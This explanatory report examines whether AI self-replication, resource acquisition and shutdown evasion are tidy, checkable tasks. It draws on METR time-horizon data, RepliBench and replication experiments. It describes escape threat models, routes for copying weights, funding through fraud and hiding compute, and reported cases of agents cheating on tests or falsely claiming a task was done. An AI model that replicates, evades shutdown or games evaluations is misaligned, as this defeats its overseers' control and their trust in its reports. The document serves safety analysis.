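# Are dangerous autonomous AI actions well-specified tasks?

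## What is the reassurance, and what makes a task well specified?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, such as a command line or a web browser, so that it can act over many steps without a person directing each one. The model is a large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run it. An agent that copied its own weights to an outside machine could therefore keep working there after its developer switched off the original. People who study how AI might escape human control usually group this action with acquiring money and computing power and with evading shutdown. They call the set autonomous replication and adaptation.

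Agents do well on programming tasks that come with clear instructions and an automatic test, and worse on work whose results people have to judge. That gap can look like a safety margin. The argument for reading it that way goes roughly as follows:

1. Agents are strong on tidy tasks, which have a clear goal and a score that a computer can work out.
2. The real world is messy.
3. An agent that escapes human control has to do so in the real world.
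4. So high scores on tidy tests overstate the danger of escape.

There is good evidence for the claims about agents and about the world. The problem is step 3, which is close to a truism as it stands. The conclusion follows only if escaping is itself a messy task, and a messy world can contain tidy tasks. A locksmith works among traffic, weather and impatient customers, but the lock still either opens or stays shut. If copying weights is similarly tidy, scores on tidy tests may predict success at it rather well, and the margin is smaller than it looks. This could be true of only some parts of an escape.

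### Time horizons

Most of the evidence on tidy tasks comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced its best-known measure, the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated rate, usually half the time. They assembled 170 tasks, from single steps that take a person a second to software projects of up to 30 hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of them, and the geometric mean of their successful times gave each task its length. Each agent then tried every task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve to the results:

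p(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the agent's horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability and gives one half at zero, so an agent has a 50% chance of success on a task as long as its horizon. For an 80% chance, the expression inside σ must equal ln 4, so with natural logarithms the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β). In the 2025 data, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

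A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take two hours for people who are new to them. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than these people, and experienced employees can also be much faster. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors issues from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it.

In that first paper, OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. They have since grown so fast that they have become hard to measure. METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026,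 it also added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the task suite it had at the time.

The reason is mostly a shortage of hard tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks in the suite take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, adds that human completion times for the long tasks are more often guessed than measured. Cheating adds to the uncertainty. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited faults in the test environment so often that its time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored those runs, and METR endorsed neither figure.

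METR published an updated set of measurements on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn in the rest of their title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new suite includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report from the news site The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, and they are not directly comparable with the older series because the tasks have changed, but they do suggest that the trend on checkable tasks has continued. METR also found that models still fell short of people on tasks that called for judgement, as Newsroom America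 reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Time horizons also vary widely by field. The original tasks all came from software and research, but METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other work, including self-driving and operating a computer through its graphical interface. Horizons for mathematics were close to those for software, but those for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models processed screen images poorly. So no single number describes what an agent can do, and an estimate for one step of an escape has to come from tasks that resemble that step.

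### METR's 16 messiness factors

METR describes its own tasks as cleaner than most paid work. To find out how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues listed 16 features that they expected to be more common in real work than in test tasks and to affect agents. Two contractors and a researcher then marked which of these features each of the longer tasks had. A task's messiness score is the number of features it has, from 0 to 16.

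The factors fall into a few groups, though the grouping here is not METR's. Four concern goals and checking:

- the scoring is not fully automatic;
- the agent does not know exactly how its work will be scored;
- a result can meet the letter of the instructions and still be useless for the implied purpose, as when a "good small model" takes a minute to produce each word;
- the agent has no ready way to check its answer as it goes.

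Three more are about mistakes. The task may depend on a resource that runs out, such as a fixed number of guesses. It may be hard to put things back as they were. Or a weak but trained person might well make an early mistake that permanently lowers the best score they can get.

Another three factors concern changing conditions. The environment may change even if the agent does nothing, the agent may have to coordinate several things in real time, or it may be hard to tell whether the agent's own action caused an effect. One factor is whether an opponent in the task actively exploits the agent's weaknesses. Four describe demands on the agent, which may have to seek out information, deal with a novel situation, modify its own tools or code, or improve its own general performance. The last factor is whether the task comes from real life without simplification.

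METR's tasks were tidy by this count, averaging 3.2 out of 16 with none above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, depending on the details. Kwa and colleagues compared agents' actual success rate on each task with the rate its length alone would predict, and found that each extra point of messiness went with a success rate about 8.1 percentage points lower relative to that prediction. The suite has no tasks above 8 to show whether this trend continues, and even within the suite messiness explains only about a quarter of the variation left over after length. If the trend did continue, the success rate would be about 47 points lower at a score of 9 than at 3.2, and close to zero at 15.

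The comparison over time is less comforting. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success rates on tasks of under an hour rose by 40 percentage points in both the messier and the tidier group. Kwa and colleagues found no plateau among the messier tasks. A fixed gap between tidy and messy work would cause a much shorter delay than a slower rate of improvement. On their figures, an agent whose true horizon is half the measured one reaches month-long tasks about 0.6 years later, while a horizon that takes twice as long to double delays this by 4.8 years. Each factor of two in a fixed gap adds one doubling time to the delay, which is a few months at the recent pace.

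There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on the messiness score. First, Kwa and colleagues concede that they chose the factors partly because current models seemed to struggle with them, which probably exaggerates the effect and may make the score a poor guide to later models. Second, changes that make a task harder for people don't always make it harder for agents. Kwa and colleagues took a task that asks for a fact from a folder of documents, gave the folders and files meaningless names, and stopped telling the solver which document to look in. The time people needed rose from 24 minutes to 53, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 also rose, from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 had often searched for the exact name in the question, which didn't quite match the name of the report, and then guessed.

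Newer evidence from inside AI companies further supports the argument from messiness. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, in its November 2026 edition, estimates how often agents complete real research tasks on their own. Its estimate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, converts such data into horizons at 80% success and gets about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the agents' favour, and nine minutes at Google. He calculates that estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer, and he argues that the gap is growing.

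Part of Naam's multiple probably has little to do with messiness. Unlike METR's contractors, OpenAI's staff know the code they work on, and METR's measurements suggest this familiarity can account for a factor of 5 to 18. His benchmark figure is also extrapolated from a general capability index, not a measured horizon. His claim about the rate of improvement is harder to dismiss, because it conflicts with what METR found in 2025 and rests on work messier than anything in METR's suite at that time. But it covers a short period, and OpenAI's own success rates rose quickly during it, so the question about rates of improvement still seems open.

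Success rates in OpenAI's data also vary widely by kind of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and in 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Both are technical work on computers, so a task isn't necessarily tidy for an agent just because it consists of software.

### Five properties that "well specified" runs together

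A task is well specified, in the sense that matters for testing, if someone has stated its success condition in advance and can check it cheaply and without judgement. In conversation the phrase often covers more than that. People also have in mind a task that the agent can try again after a failure, in surroundings that hold still, with nobody working against it. These properties come apart, as some ordinary examples show:

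| Task | Stated goal | Cheap check | Chance to retry | Stable environment | No opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a bug that an automatic test covers | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Winning a tournament game of chess | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Keeping a website online during an attack | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Writing a good research paper | partly | no | yes | mostly | yes |

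A one-line program could check whether the website is online, but keeping it online would still score several points on METR's messiness scale, so the task is both well specified and messy. Much of the disagreement about escape involves this combination. People who find the reassurance convincing focus on the defenders, the changing systems and the mistakes an agent cannot undo. Critics focus on the success condition, which is whether a working copy exists on another machine. Both can be right about the same action, and they then disagree about which of the missing properties actually stops agents.

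METR's regression cannot separate the effects of the 16 factors, because it gives them equal weight. Individual runs offer some hints. Two of the tasks that were hardest for their length asked the agent to work out a hidden function while using probes sparingly, so it could not easily check its guesses or retry freely. The 2025 data contain little evidence about opponents. A handful of tasks asked for code that would withstand an adversary, but none required an agent to compete with people or other agents.

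One reason to think that ease of checking matters most is that developers improve agents largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and so requires telling success from failure many thousands of times. METR observed in a 2026 note on the limits of its method that anything a computer can grade can also serve as a training environment. Test scores may therefore overstate real usefulness, since developers have trained heavily on such tasks. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR gave a similar warning when it reviewed Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026, saying that an index of easily checked tasks could exaggerate the real gain. It also estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at nearly twice their earlier pace, plausibly between 1.3 and 3 times.

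But the same mechanism counts against the reassurance if a dangerous action is easy to check, because the action then resembles what agents practise most, even when it has an opponent. Chess is a precedent. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, repeats a calculation by Tamay Besiroglu that uses chess instead of software as the test domain and gives programs of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days. Machines came to play chess well even though it has an opponent and irreversible moves. However, chess has fixed rules and hides nothing from the players, while people defending a computer network can change the rules during an attack by disconnecting a machine or cancelling a password. Chess therefore shows that an opponent is not always a barrier, but it is weak evidence about opponents who can change the rules.

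Another problem with the chance to retry is that it depends on the situation as much as on the task. An agent can try again after a failure that nobody notices, but an alert defender who sees the same failure may prevent another attempt.

### Who argues from messiness

The best-known arguments from messiness are about work, and the writers who make them do not draw the safety conclusion. Epoch AI tried to explain why software that can do hour-long tasks has not automated email. Its reasons are that horizons differ between fields, that useful work often needs success rates of 95% or more, and that real tasks depend on context the model lacks, such as what a person discussed last week or whether she wants the job on offer. Lee makes a similar point about workplaces, where goals shift during a project and colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether the work was good. Naam disputes the forecast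 that AI will soon automate AI research. Someone could accept all these arguments about automation and still think that agents could copy themselves.

Some of their reasons also apply to escape better than others. An agent needs to know a lot about somebody's preferences to answer her email, but hardly anything about them to move a file. A company needs high reliability before it hands over a job, but an agent that can fail unnoticed may need to succeed only once. The point about fields applies best, since an escape that required getting through a visual sign-up page would need abilities that, by METR's figures, lagged far behind the agent's programming ability.

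Kwa and colleagues at METR list self-replication outside human control among the dangerous things that sufficiently capable AI could do, and they say that measuring such capabilities can guide safeguards. They also say that their tasks may differ systematically from those that matter for risk, just as they differ from paid work. They don't say in which direction, but the reassurance rests on the assumption that the dangerous tasks are messier.

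### Replication in company policies

The question matters in practice because AI companies have written autonomous replication into their safety policies and have since changed its role there. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which links the company's safeguards to what its models can do, at first required the next level of protection for any model with this capability. In October 2024 Anthropic made the capability a checkpoint instead. Reaching it would prompt further evaluation and faster preparation of stronger safeguards, but would not bring them into force automatically. In 2026 the company removed replication from its thresholds.

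The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists autonomous replication and adaptation as a research category. Research categories cover capabilities that could lead to severe harm but do not yet meet the company's criteria for tracked categories, which have formal thresholds and required safeguards. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible before, and either sudden or impossible to remedy.

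OpenAI's stated reason is that the capability does not meet these criteria, which is different from saying that escape is too messy for agents. Anthropic's move from trigger to checkpoint does not imply that it believes the reassurance either, since a company can decide that a capability needs closer study before it needs stricter protection. At both companies, a model's success on a replication test no longer triggers stronger safeguards by itself, and more depends on how the people who read the result judge its relevance to the real world.

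## Do copying weights, acquiring resources and evading shutdown have clear success conditions?

An escaped agent would need to copy its weights, acquire resources and evade shutdown to carry on without human help, but the success conditions for these tasks are quite different. Copying weights has an end state that a machine can check. Acquiring resources has a running total but no natural stopping point. Evading shutdown is easy to check at any one moment, but nobody can confirm lasting success until much later.

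### Autonomous replication and adaptation

The grouping dates from 2023, when METR was still called ARC Evals. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, defined autonomous replication and adaptation by four things that a system must be able to do by itself:

1. make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime;
2. use money or other resources to get more computing power;
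3. install its own weights and harness (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) on new systems, and improve itself;
4. recognise when a strategy is failing and adopt another.

The first three abilities mostly produce something a computer could check, but the fourth does not. An agent that drops a plan may be right to do so or may have given up too early, and often this becomes clear only later. So from the start, the definition included abilities both with and without clear success conditions.

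Kinniment and colleagues left stealing weights off the list because they wanted a threshold that would still be useful if someone else had already leaked or stolen them.

A clear success condition did not make a task easy for the AI models of 2023. Researchers tested four agents, built on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, on 12 tasks, several of which had clear end states. One task was to install an openly available model on a rented server and confirm that it could generate text. Another was to make sure that the agent's own program would restart if it stopped. No agent completed either task, and in the restart task one agent issued a command that would have stopped its own program if the program had been running on that machine. The agents completed only four of the easiest tasks, such as finding a password in a file system.

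Not every task had a clear success condition, either. One asked the agent to deceive a volunteer by email, and METR's staff had to play the volunteer and judge whether the deception was convincing. According to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Anthropic's version of the threat model put more emphasis on offensive abilities, including deceiving people and exploiting security flaws. Companies have therefore used similar names for somewhat different sets of tasks.

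*The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (METR, November 2024) describes how these abilities could lead to serious harm. Agents first get a capable model's weights, after somebody publishes, leaks or steals them or the model copies itself out. The agents then earn money, buy computing power and grow into a large population. They make this population hard for the authorities to shut down and eventually use it to cause harm.

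METR looked for barriers that would stop this process and found none it considered decisive. It thought a small share of existing online fraud would bring in enough money for substantial growth. Customer identity checks might slow down agents trying to buy hardware, but probably would not stop them. METR also consulted experts on concealment and concluded that competent agents could probably hide most of their computing from the authorities.

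METR asked whether the world would stop "competent" agents, meaning agents that carried out each stage well. Whether agents can do so is a separate question, so METR's answer is compatible with the view that some stages are still too messy for them.

### Copying

A copy works if the model on the second machine answers a question, which a short program can test. Some definitions are stricter. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) requires a complete, functional replica that includes the weights, the application code and the software environment they run in. This is still easy to check, for instance by giving the copy a small job that needs all three.

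The difficulty of copying weights depends heavily on which weights the agent copies. An agent that runs on a company's private model usually can't access its own weights. METR's 2023 agents sent requests to the model over the internet and ran their commands on a separate machine, so they could not have copied the weights directly from that machine. Such an agent would first have to get into a system that the company guards. The files are also large. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up a terabyte and needs specialised hardware to run.

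Copying another model's weights can be much simpler, because developers have published many models for anyone to download. An agent that runs on a published model can obtain its own weights in the same way. But if an agent based on a private model installs a published one, the result is a different, often less capable agent. Whether this counts as self-replication is partly a matter of definition, and METR's 2023 wording requires the system's "own weights".

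The agent can also copy only its prompt and harness, without the weights. OpenClaw, an open-source harness that became popular in early 2026, keeps what distinguishes one agent from another in a few text files totaling about 50 kilobytes, and anyone can download the rest. The copy sends its requests to a commercial model, as the original did, so it has to pay for the service or find a free one. A company that can tell the copy apart from ordinary customers can refuse to serve it, but the copy could move to another provider or to a published model.

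These forms of copying all have equally clear success conditions, but only stealing guarded weights means getting past someone who is trying to prevent the copying. The forms that are easiest for agents are also less alarming in themselves, because they spread either a model that anyone could already run or an agent that a provider can cut off.

### Acquiring resources

Checking a bank balance or hours of computing is as easy as checking whether weights were copied, but no particular amount counts as finished. One of METR's 2023 agents had a standing instruction that its ultimate goal was "to gain and maintain control of as many resources as possible". No score could mark that goal as complete, and METR graded the agent only on the specific task it received in each run. Any test of resource acquisition similarly needs a target or a deadline.

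One natural threshold for an agent that wants to replicate is whether each copy earns more a month than it costs to run, because otherwise the population can't pay for its own growth. This condition is precise, and an agent could check it from its own accounts.

The running total of money is a good measure of an agent's progress but a poor guide to how much risk it should take. Money is useful only while the agent can spend it, and a bank may freeze an account long after a payment has arrived. The total also doesn't include the attention the agent attracted while earning the money. A slow, legal source of income might be worth more to an agent in hiding than a fast, illegal one, even if the illegal one produces a higher balance.

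### Evading shutdown

It is easy to check whether a program is running now. But evading shutdown means continuing to run, so a single check can show that an agent has failed, but not that it has succeeded lastingly. An agent that is still running after a month may have hidden well, or the defenders may not have started looking.

Tests avoid this problem by setting a time limit and simplifying the opposition. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes a scenario in which the agent has to keep its service available while an automated process periodically removes services to free up resources. This puts the agent under pressure, but the process follows a fixed routine, whereas a human security team could investigate how the agent survived and change tactics.

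The agent also can't observe whether anyone has noticed it, even though this matters most to its success. Defenders who find one copy may leave it alone while they search for the others. Every check the agent runs on itself would then pass until the defenders removed it.

Some writers argue that replication largely solves this problem, because defenders would have to remove every copy. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) says that once an agent starts to spread there is "no single off switch". *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes the related point that no single organisation could order a shutdown across all the systems involved. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) goes further, claiming that once an AI can replicate reliably, monitoring its requests or shutting down servers becomes ineffective.

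These are reasonable descriptions of what would follow if agents replicated on a large scale, but they are not evidence that agents can. The claim in *The AI Risk Spectrum* depends on agents replicating "reliably", which is most of what is in dispute. Even without a single off switch, each company can remove the copies on its own machines. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* adds measures that an organisation can take before anything goes wrong, such as limiting the number of agents and their total spending.

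### Rating the actions for messiness

The table below rates the three actions on seven of METR's 16 messiness factors. The ratings are this report's own analysis, not METR's. Each cell has two ratings, the first for the action as evaluators usually test it and the second for the action in the real world. "Yes" means the factor is present, which makes the task messier. The ratings for copying assume that an agent is copying its own weights from a company that guards them.

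| Messiness factor | Copying weights (test → world) | Acquiring resources (test → world) | Evading shutdown (test → world) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer cannot fully score the result | no → no | no → no | no → partly |
| The agent has no ready way to check its progress | no → no | no → no | no → yes |
| The task uses up something hard to replace | no → partly | partly → yes | no → partly |
| An early mistake is likely to do permanent damage | no → yes | no → partly | no → yes |
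| The environment changes by itself | no → partly | no → yes | partly → yes |
| Causes are hard to tell apart | no → no | no → yes | no → yes |
| An opponent exploits weaknesses | no → yes | no → yes | partly → yes |

Some of these ratings are open to dispute. Evading shutdown is rated "partly" in the first row because a computer can score survival for a fixed period but not indefinite survival. The ratings for tests of evading shutdown also depend on how the test is designed. For example, a scripted process that removes services is a kind of opponent, but it hardly exploits weaknesses.

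For acquiring resources, the rating for early mistakes is only "partly" because an agent can often earn back lost money, though it may not be able to recover a blocked account. One could also argue that an agent seeking money can't easily check its progress, since its balance doesn't show whether a bank is investigating it. If the agent copies published weights instead of guarded ones, the ratings for early mistakes and opponents both fall to "no", at least until it has to find a machine to run them on.

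Tests and the world differ mainly in the lower rows. For copying weights and acquiring resources, the first two rows are the same in both, so tests represent the goal and the means of checking it fairly well. The main thing they leave out is the surroundings. Evading shutdown is the exception, because in the world the agent also loses its ability to check its own progress.

### How vague goals lead to clear subgoals

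An agent with a final goal that nobody could score, such as making the world more beautiful, could still pursue subgoals that are easy to score. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced systems of almost any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, because both are useful for almost any purpose, unless their designers counteracted these tendencies.

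Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), from Omohundro's own website, gives the example of a robot that plays chess. The robot needs computing power to choose its moves and could use money to buy chess books and hire tutors, so it would form subgoals of getting more of both. A system might also copy itself and spread the copies out geographically, so that losing any one would matter less.

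The argument doesn't depend on chess having a clear final goal. More money would help an agent that wants to make the world more beautiful just as it would help a chess player, and the bank balance is equally easy to check in either case. A vague instruction can therefore still involve tasks with clear success conditions, so the reassurance can't be defended by saying that rogue agents would be held back because their final aims would be hard to specify.

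However, Omohundro's argument covers what an idealised agent would pursue, but not how far it would go. The chess robot has a reason to want more computing power, but something still has to determine how much to spend on it and when the risk of being switched off is too high. If the robot's final goal is vague, those trade-offs are vague too. The argument also cannot show that today's language models have such drives, only why an agent with them could turn an unclear aim into tasks with clear success conditions.

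### Work without a customer

A clear success condition may help agents more with these actions than with ordinary work, because ordinary work usually has a customer with further requirements. Those requirements can matter a great deal in software. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two open-source projects. Its code passed the projects' own tests in 38% of attempts (±19 percentage points), but METR's staff reviewed 15 attempts by hand and found none that the projects could have used without further work.

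Four of those 15 attempts passed all the tests. Only one of the four had a fault in its main function, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need about 26 minutes to fix a passing attempt, compared with an average of 1.3 hours for the original developers to do a task from scratch.

These numbers are small, and the two projects have stricter standards than most. In a larger follow-up, *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR asked four open-source maintainers to review 296 pieces of code by five models without telling them who had written it. The maintainers also reviewed a sample of human-written code that the projects had already accepted, and turned down about a third of it. After adjusting for this inconsistency, METR found that they would have rejected roughly half of the models'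 code that passed the automatic tests. METR notes that the agents had one attempt each and no feedback, so the result doesn't show that they were incapable of meeting the standards.

A stolen copy of a model still runs if the code that installed it is ugly and undocumented, because nobody has to approve that code. Most of the faults in the attempts that passed METR's tests in 2025 were of this kind, so an automatic score might overstate an agent's ability to copy itself less than it overstates the agent's usefulness to a software project. The size of the difference is unknown, because a fault in the code's main function would matter in both cases.

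The argument works best for a single step. In its 2025 update, METR considered whether documentation and code quality might matter less when AI systems do the engineering. It thought this somewhat unlikely, because such standards become more useful as projects grow. If an agent had to maintain its own software for months, the shortcuts it took at the beginning would make its later work harder.

Another objection is that security teams, like customers, have unstated standards, and an agent may learn what looks suspicious to them only by doing it. I think this is right about guarded weights and long-term survival, but defenders differ from customers in ways that matter. A copy can keep running until somebody finds it, without first needing approval as new code in a project does. Defenders also see only a fraction of what happens on their networks, while customers inspect most of what they pay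 for. One difference makes the agent's task harder, because a customer who rejects something usually explains why and allows another attempt, which a defender has no reason to do. So the absence of a customer helps the agent most where nobody is monitoring it.

### Training on checkable tasks

METR's point about training on whatever a computer can grade applies directly to copying weights, since a developer could reward every attempt that left a copy that responded to a prompt. Rewarding good judgement about when to attempt an escape would be much harder, because nobody has an easy way to grade it.

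Developers don't have to train agents to escape, and they have good reasons not to. This is more reassuring about escape as a whole than about its parts, some of which are ordinary engineering work. Companies want agents to be good at installing models on rented servers and making programs restart after a crash, and these tasks require much the same skills whether or not anyone has authorised them.

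Some early evidence suggests that such skills carry over. Kinniment and colleagues compared a pre-release version of GPT-4 with the released one, which OpenAI had trained further to be helpful and harmless. The released version completed a few more of the 12 tasks, although nothing suggests that OpenAI had trained it to replicate. The comparison is weak because it covers few tasks and the older version could process less text at once. Still, it shows that harmlessness training doesn't necessarily reduce these abilities.

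The developer's restraint also doesn't bind other people who hold the model's weights. They can train it further for their own purposes, which is one reason METR designed its 2023 threshold to cover leaked and stolen models. Publishing a realistic automatic test of replication is also risky, because others can use it to train models to replicate.

Evading human defenders is harder to practise. If a security team removes an agent after three weeks, the episode yields only one result, and it may not be clear which action gave the agent away. Training against simulated defenders would be faster, but the agent's success against people would then depend on how closely the simulated defenders resembled real ones.

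This advantage of checkable tasks may also shrink. METR's 2025 update raises the possibility that language models could judge and reward work that no simple program can grade. If this works well, a clear success condition will matter less for training, which would weaken the argument from trainability. But this would offer little reassurance, because agents would then also be improving at the messy tasks.

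## What have tests of self-replication found?

A working copy is easy to recognise, so researchers have been able to test self-replication in several ways. In 2023, Kinniment and colleagues asked agents to install a model on a rented server, and none succeeded. By 2026, agents could break into a machine, install a model there and have the copy attack the next machine, although researchers had deliberately made the machines easy to break into.

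Most of these tests measure whether an agent can replicate itself when told to. A high score is no evidence that it would try without being told. A low score doesn't always mean that the agent lacks the ability, because an agent also fails a task if it refuses to do it.

### RepliBench

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published *RepliBench*, a set of tests of the components of self-replication. It covers four abilities: obtaining model weights, getting a copy running on new machines, obtaining money or computing power, and persistence, which here means keeping access to those machines and staying out of human control. It has 86 tasks in 20 families, though AISI's announcement also gives the number of tasks as 65.

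The tasks range from creating a cryptocurrency wallet to building software that controls a network of machines according to a fixed specification. In one family, the agent has to send a model's weights to another server despite security measures of varying strength. In another, it has to set up a copy of itself on another machine, and the copy then has to do the same. AISI ran all the tasks in isolated environments and, where it could, simulated outside services such as payment companies.

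AISI tested seven models and scored them on each task family by the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on nine when only the hardest variants counted. This measure is generous, because an agent that succeeds only 7% of the time has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. An escaping agent would get ten attempts only if nobody reacted to the failures.

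The models did best on tasks with well-defined interfaces, such as navigating a cloud company's website and renting a machine of the right size. They failed completely at a simulated identity check, which AISI expected to become easier as image generation improved. They also struggled to set up robust, lasting deployments and to get weights past the more realistic defences. Moving weights to another server has a clear success condition, but that was not enough to make the task easy.

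The pattern was similar in the third quarter of 2025, when the leading models were best at obtaining money and computing power and weaker at deploying copies and maintaining access, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI's overall measure of these abilities rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, a paper by Palisade Research. RepliBench scores the steps separately, so the 60% is not a model's chance of replicating. AISI adds that the improvement was in controlled, simplified environments.

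AISI designed the benchmark mainly to support arguments that a model can't replicate. If a model lacks any of the abilities that replication requires, it probably can't do it. But one that passes every component might still fail to replicate, because it would have to carry out the steps in order and deal with the consequences of its own earlier mistakes. AISI acknowledges that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate or would try to.

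The argument from failure is limited too, because it works only if every route to replication requires the abilities on the list. AISI acknowledges this with the phrase "under the model we are considering". An agent that can't pass an identity check may be unable to open an account with a cloud company, but it doesn't need one if it can take over somebody else's machine, as the agents did in the later tests by Palisade and Anthropic.

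AISI also noticed agents avoiding tasks in ways that lowered their scores. Some claimed to have finished without doing anything. Others refused after noticing that the environment was simulated, or skipped parts of a task that seemed ethically dubious. A developer who used such failures as evidence that a model can't do a task would be relying partly on its reluctance, which different instructions or further training might remove.

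### Copying to a machine the agent can already use

In the simplest test of a complete copy, the agent doesn't have to break in anywhere. Pan and colleagues at Fudan University, whose 2025 paper claims self-replication with no human intervention, gave agents direct access to the target machine. They tested 32 AI systems over hundreds of trials and reported that 11 could replicate. Some of the successful models had only 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer. Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, succeeded in 70% of its trials, according to Palisade. (An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights.)

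In an earlier study, the same group required the copy to have the same functions as the original, be separate from it, and keep running after the replication. These conditions are clear, and a researcher can check them within minutes.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested some of their own models on replication tasks and concluded that the risk was minimal. Pan and colleagues say they followed the same protocol and reached a different conclusion. The two results may be compatible, because the models were different and the harness can greatly affect performance. Palisade credits the 70% result partly to the simple harness that Pan and colleagues built.

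Readers of the group's earlier study objected that the result was modest. The agent mostly copied and ran files, wrote short scripts and looked for errors, and it had some ready-made scripts. Computer viruses have copied themselves for decades without any of this. I think these readers are right that the work was ordinary, but that doesn't support the claim that replication is too messy for agents. If copying is ordinary technical work once an agent has access to a machine, any protection has to come from the other steps.

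### Spreading across household devices

The next test had agents spread through a network, but made breaking in trivial. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 12 October 2026) reports on experiments at Anthropic with the kind of computing power found in cheap household devices, such as television boxes and smart ovens. Press accounts sometimes conflate the experiments, although they tested different things.

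One experiment tested only hardware. The researchers bought 15 television boxes for about $55 each and split Google's Gemma, a model with 26 billion parameters, across them. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (short words or parts of words) a second, so a 300-word answer would take about 17 minutes. According to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, the researchers split and installed the model themselves. The experiment therefore showed that such devices can host a model, but not that a model can copy itself onto them.

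In another experiment, an agent running Qwen3.5-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model, had to install a small Llama model and get it working on nine types of unfamiliar hardware, including a development board and a gaming PC. It succeeded on eight. This work is fiddly because components can be missing or versions incompatible, but it has most of the properties of a tidy task. The computer reports errors as they happen, nobody is working against the agent, and the agent can usually try again.

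Agents also got better at this when they could learn from earlier attempts. The researchers had each generation of the nine-billion-parameter model pass notes to the next on what had worked and failed. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* reports that the success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to between 61% and 84% in later ones. This is some evidence of adaptation, which METR's 2023 definition also required. However, the conditions were favourable, since a failed installation is obvious and sets the agent back little. Notes would help less if, for example, a bank closed the agent's account without giving a reason.

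The end-to-end test used different machines from the television boxes and the nine types of hardware. 华尔街见闻 describes them as eight cloud machines in an isolated network. *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site, reports that the replication experiment ran on the boxes, but according to Centrum.cz the devices were emulated. The agent had to find a machine, get onto it, install a model and move on to the next. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other.

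These counts come from press accounts. The summary on Anthropic's page gives no trial numbers and says that "GLM-5.2 and stronger models" could complete the sequence in simplified tests. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* describes GLM-5.2 as the only open-weight model tested that completed the sequence. Both statements can be true if the stronger models were not open-weight.

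Two features of the test make its result less alarming than it sounds. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026) reports that the machines had a connection that required no password, and that Anthropic described the outcome as an "upper bound on real-world success". According to the same article, GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server because it was far too large for the devices, and it installed a small Llama model on each of them. If so, the machines it reached did not hold copies of the agent doing the work. Switching off that server would have ended the spread, unless the small models could have continued alone.

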